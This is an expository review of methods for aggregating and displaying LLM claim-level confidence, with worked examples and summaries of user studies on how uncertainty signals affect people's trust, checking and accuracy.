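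Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to state its confidence in each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. For training they knew only whether the final result was right, so they combined the step confidences into one number and rewarded the model when that number matched the outcome. They multiplied the confidences for one version of the model and took the lowest for another.

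Wrong solutions often contained several errors, so the steps were not independent. Wu and colleagues describe a wrong solution with ten steps, each rated at 80%. Multiplying these ratings gives the whole solution a reasonable confidence of 11%, but 80% is too high for the steps. If the lowest step rating is used as the solution's confidence instead, the model can reach 11% only by rating a step at 11%, which encourages it to identify the weakest step.

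The table compares the two versions on 100 very hard problems, with GPT-5 judging the individual steps. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| | Multiplied | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, whole solutions | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, single steps | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Calibration error, whole solutions | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Calibration error, single steps | 0.31 | 0.26 |

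Multiplying the scores worked better for judging the whole solution, while taking the lowest score worked better for judging the steps. A developer who tunes claim scores until multiplying them gives an accurate score for the whole answer could therefore end up with worse flags on individual claims. The result may not carry over to biographies, where one wrong detail rarely makes the rest wrong.

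Inferring the reliability of individual claims from that of the whole answer is no easier. Wu and colleagues also studied a second network that estimated, as the model wrote, whether the solution would succeed. Its estimate fell when the model detected a contradiction, not at the earlier step that had caused it, so a flag based on the estimate would mark the wrong place.

### Averages, worst claims and weights

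*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) combines claim scores by taking their average or minimum. A system can then use the result to accept the answer, reject it or pass it to a person.

Suppose someone asks why Dorothy Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize, and the answer gives a reason and nine background details. The table compares four ways of combining the confidence scores for these ten claims. In the first two columns, one claim has a 60% chance of being true and each of the others has a 99% chance. In the last column, all ten claims have the same chance.

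| Method | Doubt about the reason | Doubt about one detail | Doubt spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Lowest score | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| Product, if errors are independent | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| Weighted average, half the weight on the reason | 80% | 97% | 95% |

The average of the claims' probabilities is the expected share of true claims, even when errors occur together. But a model can raise it by adding safe statements, such as that Oxford is in England. A longer answer can also have a higher average but more errors. For example, an answer with 5 false claims out of 100 is 95% correct, while one with 1 false claim out of 10 is 90% correct. *LoGU* (2024), which trains models to express doubt in long answers, therefore reports the number of incorrect claims as well as the share of correct ones.

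Bouchard and colleagues tested how well average claim scores track the share of true claims in an answer. On biographies, methods that treat claims as points in a network did best. On another dataset, these methods were rarely competitive, and scores that measure whether sampled answers contradict a claim did best. So developers would need to test a method on the kind of answer their users will read. Even a score that tracks the share of true claims perfectly might not show that the one false claim is an important one, such as the reason someone won a prize.

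The lowest score makes a single weak claim visible, but it is the same whether that claim is the reason or a detail. It is also usually too high as a probability that the whole answer is true, because the other claims have to be true as well. In the example with 40 claims, the lowest score is 98%, but the probability that all of them are true is only 45%. Real scores are also imprecise, and the lowest of 40 imprecise scores will often be low by chance, so long answers tend to look worse than short ones.

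*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) uses a question about the planets to argue for weighting claims by importance. If every claim counts equally, an answer that leaves out that there are eight planets gets the same high score as one that leaves out that Venus is a planet. An answer that says there are nine planets also gets the same high score as one that mixes up the order of Earth and Venus, although only the first gets the main point wrong.

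In the Hodgkin example, too, only the weighted average separates doubt about the reason from doubt about a detail. But the resulting 80% is hard to interpret, since the reason has only a 60% chance of being true. Showing the main claim's score on its own would be clearer, though someone has to decide which claim is the main one. The decade in which Hodgkin taught Margaret Thatcher is a detail to most readers but could be the main point for Thatcher's biographer.

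The main claim's score depends on how the other claims support it. Suppose three independent claims each have a 90% chance of being true. If the main claim needs all three, the chance that they all hold is 73%. If any one of them is enough, the chance that at least one holds is 99.9%. A list of separate claims doesn't show which case applies.

### Omissions

None of these methods can detect omissions. An answer about ibuprofen might correctly describe its uses and the usual dose without mentioning that people with stomach ulcers should generally avoid it. Every claim would be true and could score high, and there would be no text to flag for the missing warning.

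A system would need a list of what the answer should contain in order to detect the omission. A test developer can write such a list for a question about the planets, but a chatbot would have to produce one for every question it receives, and could leave the same warning off the list. Deleting doubtful claims, as conformal factuality does, can also cause omissions while raising the average score of the remaining claims.

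### Doubt by word, by step and for the whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues compared the effects of showing doubt at different levels of the same answers. Their 192 participants lived in the United States and did not work in medicine, and most had a university degree. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether spironolactone is an approved drug for acne in the United States (it isn't). GPT-4o-mini had written one or two paragraphs on each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or search the web before giving their own answer.

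Four groups of 48 people saw the same text with different signs of doubt:

| Level | Where the score came from | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| None | No score | Plain text |
| Word | The probability the model gave each word | Red shading, with a threshold that participants could move |
| Reasoning step | Doubt stated by the model and then calibrated | A diagram of a central claim and the arguments for and against it |
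| Whole answer | Doubt stated by the model | One percentage and a red bar |

The results below are estimates from statistical models that adjust for differences between participants and between questions. A separate table in the paper gives somewhat different figures, apparently without this adjustment. For example, agreement with wrong answers in the group shown no signs of doubt is 47.2% in that table and 51.7% here.

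| | None | Word | Step | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreement when the AI was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Shading words significantly raised participants' agreement with the AI, by almost the same amount whether its answers were right or wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level signs reassure people about particular parts of a text. That seems plausible, since a long text with a few red words also has many words that look fine. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

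The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking. Participants opened a link on an estimated 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without signs of doubt, and web searches fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that people use the diagram instead of outside sources.

The drop in searches seems to come mainly from questions the AI got right, where a search was less necessary. Participants with the diagram searched on 33.9% of questions when the AI was wrong and on 15.7% when it was right. The group without signs of doubt searched on 34.2% overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The link figures are harder to interpret because, for the same group, the paper also gives rates of 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which don't fit an overall rate of 31.8%.

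The score for the whole answer did not significantly change agreement or checking, but like the diagram, it made participants less confident in their own answers. The score could help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The wrong answers had doubt scores of 42%, 55%, 75% and 87%, while three of the right ones had 7%, 21% and 52%. Someone who rejected every answer scoring above 50% would have judged at least five of the eight correctly. Participants who had the score, the text, the links and a search tool did about as well as that.

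The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each level also had its own scoring method and graphic. Participants might have agreed less often if the red shading had marked words that were likely to be false, and a plain list of steps might not have reduced checking as the diagram did. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design by arguing that each level needs different methods in practice, and that using one method for all of them would be unrealistic. This makes the experiment a fair comparison of three existing kinds of display. To isolate the effect of the level of detail, researchers would have to show the same set of claim scores either claim by claim or combined into a single number.

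The task also reduced each answer to one yes or no, so the experiment did not record whether participants who agreed with the conclusion also believed false details in the surrounding paragraphs.

### What "I'm not sure, but…" does

An answer-level signal can also be a few words at the start. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight medical questions of the same kind, again with half of the AI answers wrong. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had written the AI answers in 2023. For two of the groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers chose these answers at random, so the doubt did not indicate which ones were wrong.

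These figures are also estimates from fitted models:

| | No doubt expressed | First person | Impersonal | No AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

People in the last group never saw the AI answers, so their agreement shows how often they reached the same answer by themselves.

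First-person doubt significantly lowered readers' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal wording had smaller, nonsignificant effects. An exploratory analysis that separated right from wrong AI answers suggests that the first-person group rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

The expressions of doubt probably helped people tell right answers from wrong ones by making them check, even though the doubt was placed at random. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. The doubt didn't need to be accurate, because the search supplied the information. This fits the result that Bo and colleagues got with a fixed reminder to verify.

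The group without AI was the most accurate because the system was wrong half of the time. If people kept behaving as they did here, access to the AI would improve accuracy once about 75% of its answers were right, or about 58% if it expressed doubt in the first person. However, participants who saw first-person doubt were less willing to use the system again (2.91 against 3.25 on a 5-point scale).

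Kim and colleagues also provide a rough test of whether readers treat the absence of doubt as approval, though for whole answers rather than individual claims. When an answer was wrong but included no expression of doubt, the first-person group was correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the group that never saw any doubt. Seeing doubt in some answers seems to have made the first-person group more careful about the rest. The impersonal group was correct 32.8% of the time, so it showed no sign of extra caution or extra trust. Kim and colleagues did not test these differences for significance.

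Words had a clearer effect on agreement in this experiment than the percentage did in the one by Villavicencio and colleagues, but that doesn't show that words work better. Participants in the later experiment were more sceptical, agreeing with 67% of answers that showed no doubt, compared with 81% in the earlier one. They also had a search box next to each answer, so an additional sign of doubt may have reduced their agreement less.

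### Estimating how many claims are wrong

To test directly whether readers can judge the reliability of a whole answer, researchers could ask them how many of its claims are false, with and without claim flags, and compare their estimates with the true number. A brief search of the literature found no such experiment.

The existing ratings only partly show how well readers judge the accuracy of a whole answer. Do and Geyer asked people to rate how correct a biography seemed on a 5-point scale, but those ratings can't be compared with an exact true value. In "Highlight All the Phrases", most of the designs raised trust in an answer that was about half wrong, but trust is not an estimate of accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, studied how accurate people believe a model's answers to be, using multiple-choice and short-answer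 questions. People overestimated accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no better. Wording that reflected the model's own confidence brought people's beliefs closer to the actual accuracy. Long answers could plausibly inflate confidence in the same way as long explanations.

Readers who see flags might simply count them, which can mislead badly. The example detector, with 75% recall and a 12.5% false-alarm rate, would put about 5 flags on a 40-claim answer without a single error. To estimate the number of false claims, a reader would have to calculate

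(number of flags − f × n) / (r − f)

where n is the number of claims, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. Ten flags suggest 8 false claims, six suggest about 2, and five suggest none. Few readers would guess that halving the flags can take the expected errors from 8 to zero.

The formula is also unreliable for a single answer. An answer with 2 false claims would typically get between 4 and 8 flags, for which the formula would give estimates from 0 to about 5 false claims. Adding up each claim's calibrated probability of being false is better, because it uses the scores themselves and not only whether they passed the threshold. The sum is the expected number of false claims, even if the errors are not independent.

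### Showing both signals together

Showing both claim-level flags and a line above the text about the whole answer could cover what each misses. In the answer with 40 claims at 98%, the absence of flags would look reassuring, but readers could see from the line that the chance of at least one error is about even. In an answer with a solid conclusion and two doubtful details, readers could see from the line that the conclusion is well supported and from the flags which details to leave out or look up.

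Such displays also give people one more signal to interpret, which can confuse them. A reader who sees a warning that the answer probably contains an error, but no flagged claims, may conclude that either the warning or the flagging is broken, although both are right. Mei and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly worked on estimating model uncertainty and have left open how people should handle many signals across a long answer.

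The signal for the whole answer also has to be informative. HILL showed an overall confidence score next to its highlights, but the score was almost the same for right and wrong answers. A score like that could discourage readers from checking a passage that was correctly highlighted.

Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram comes closest to a tested combination, since it showed scores for both the central claim and the arguments. It left accuracy unchanged and reduced checking. No group saw the arguments' scores without the central one, so the effect of combining them remains unknown. The researchers had also reviewed the material by hand to remove obvious conflicts, such as an answer with little doubt overall but much doubt at every step. A chatbot that generates both signals automatically would sometimes show readers such conflicts.

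An expected number of false claims would probably conflict with the flags less often than a separately generated confidence score, because it is calculated from the same claim scores as the flags. Readers who see "About 2 of these 40 claims are probably wrong" would also learn that a page with six flags is mostly sound. The interface would still need a separate score for the main conclusion, and neither number would account for omissions.
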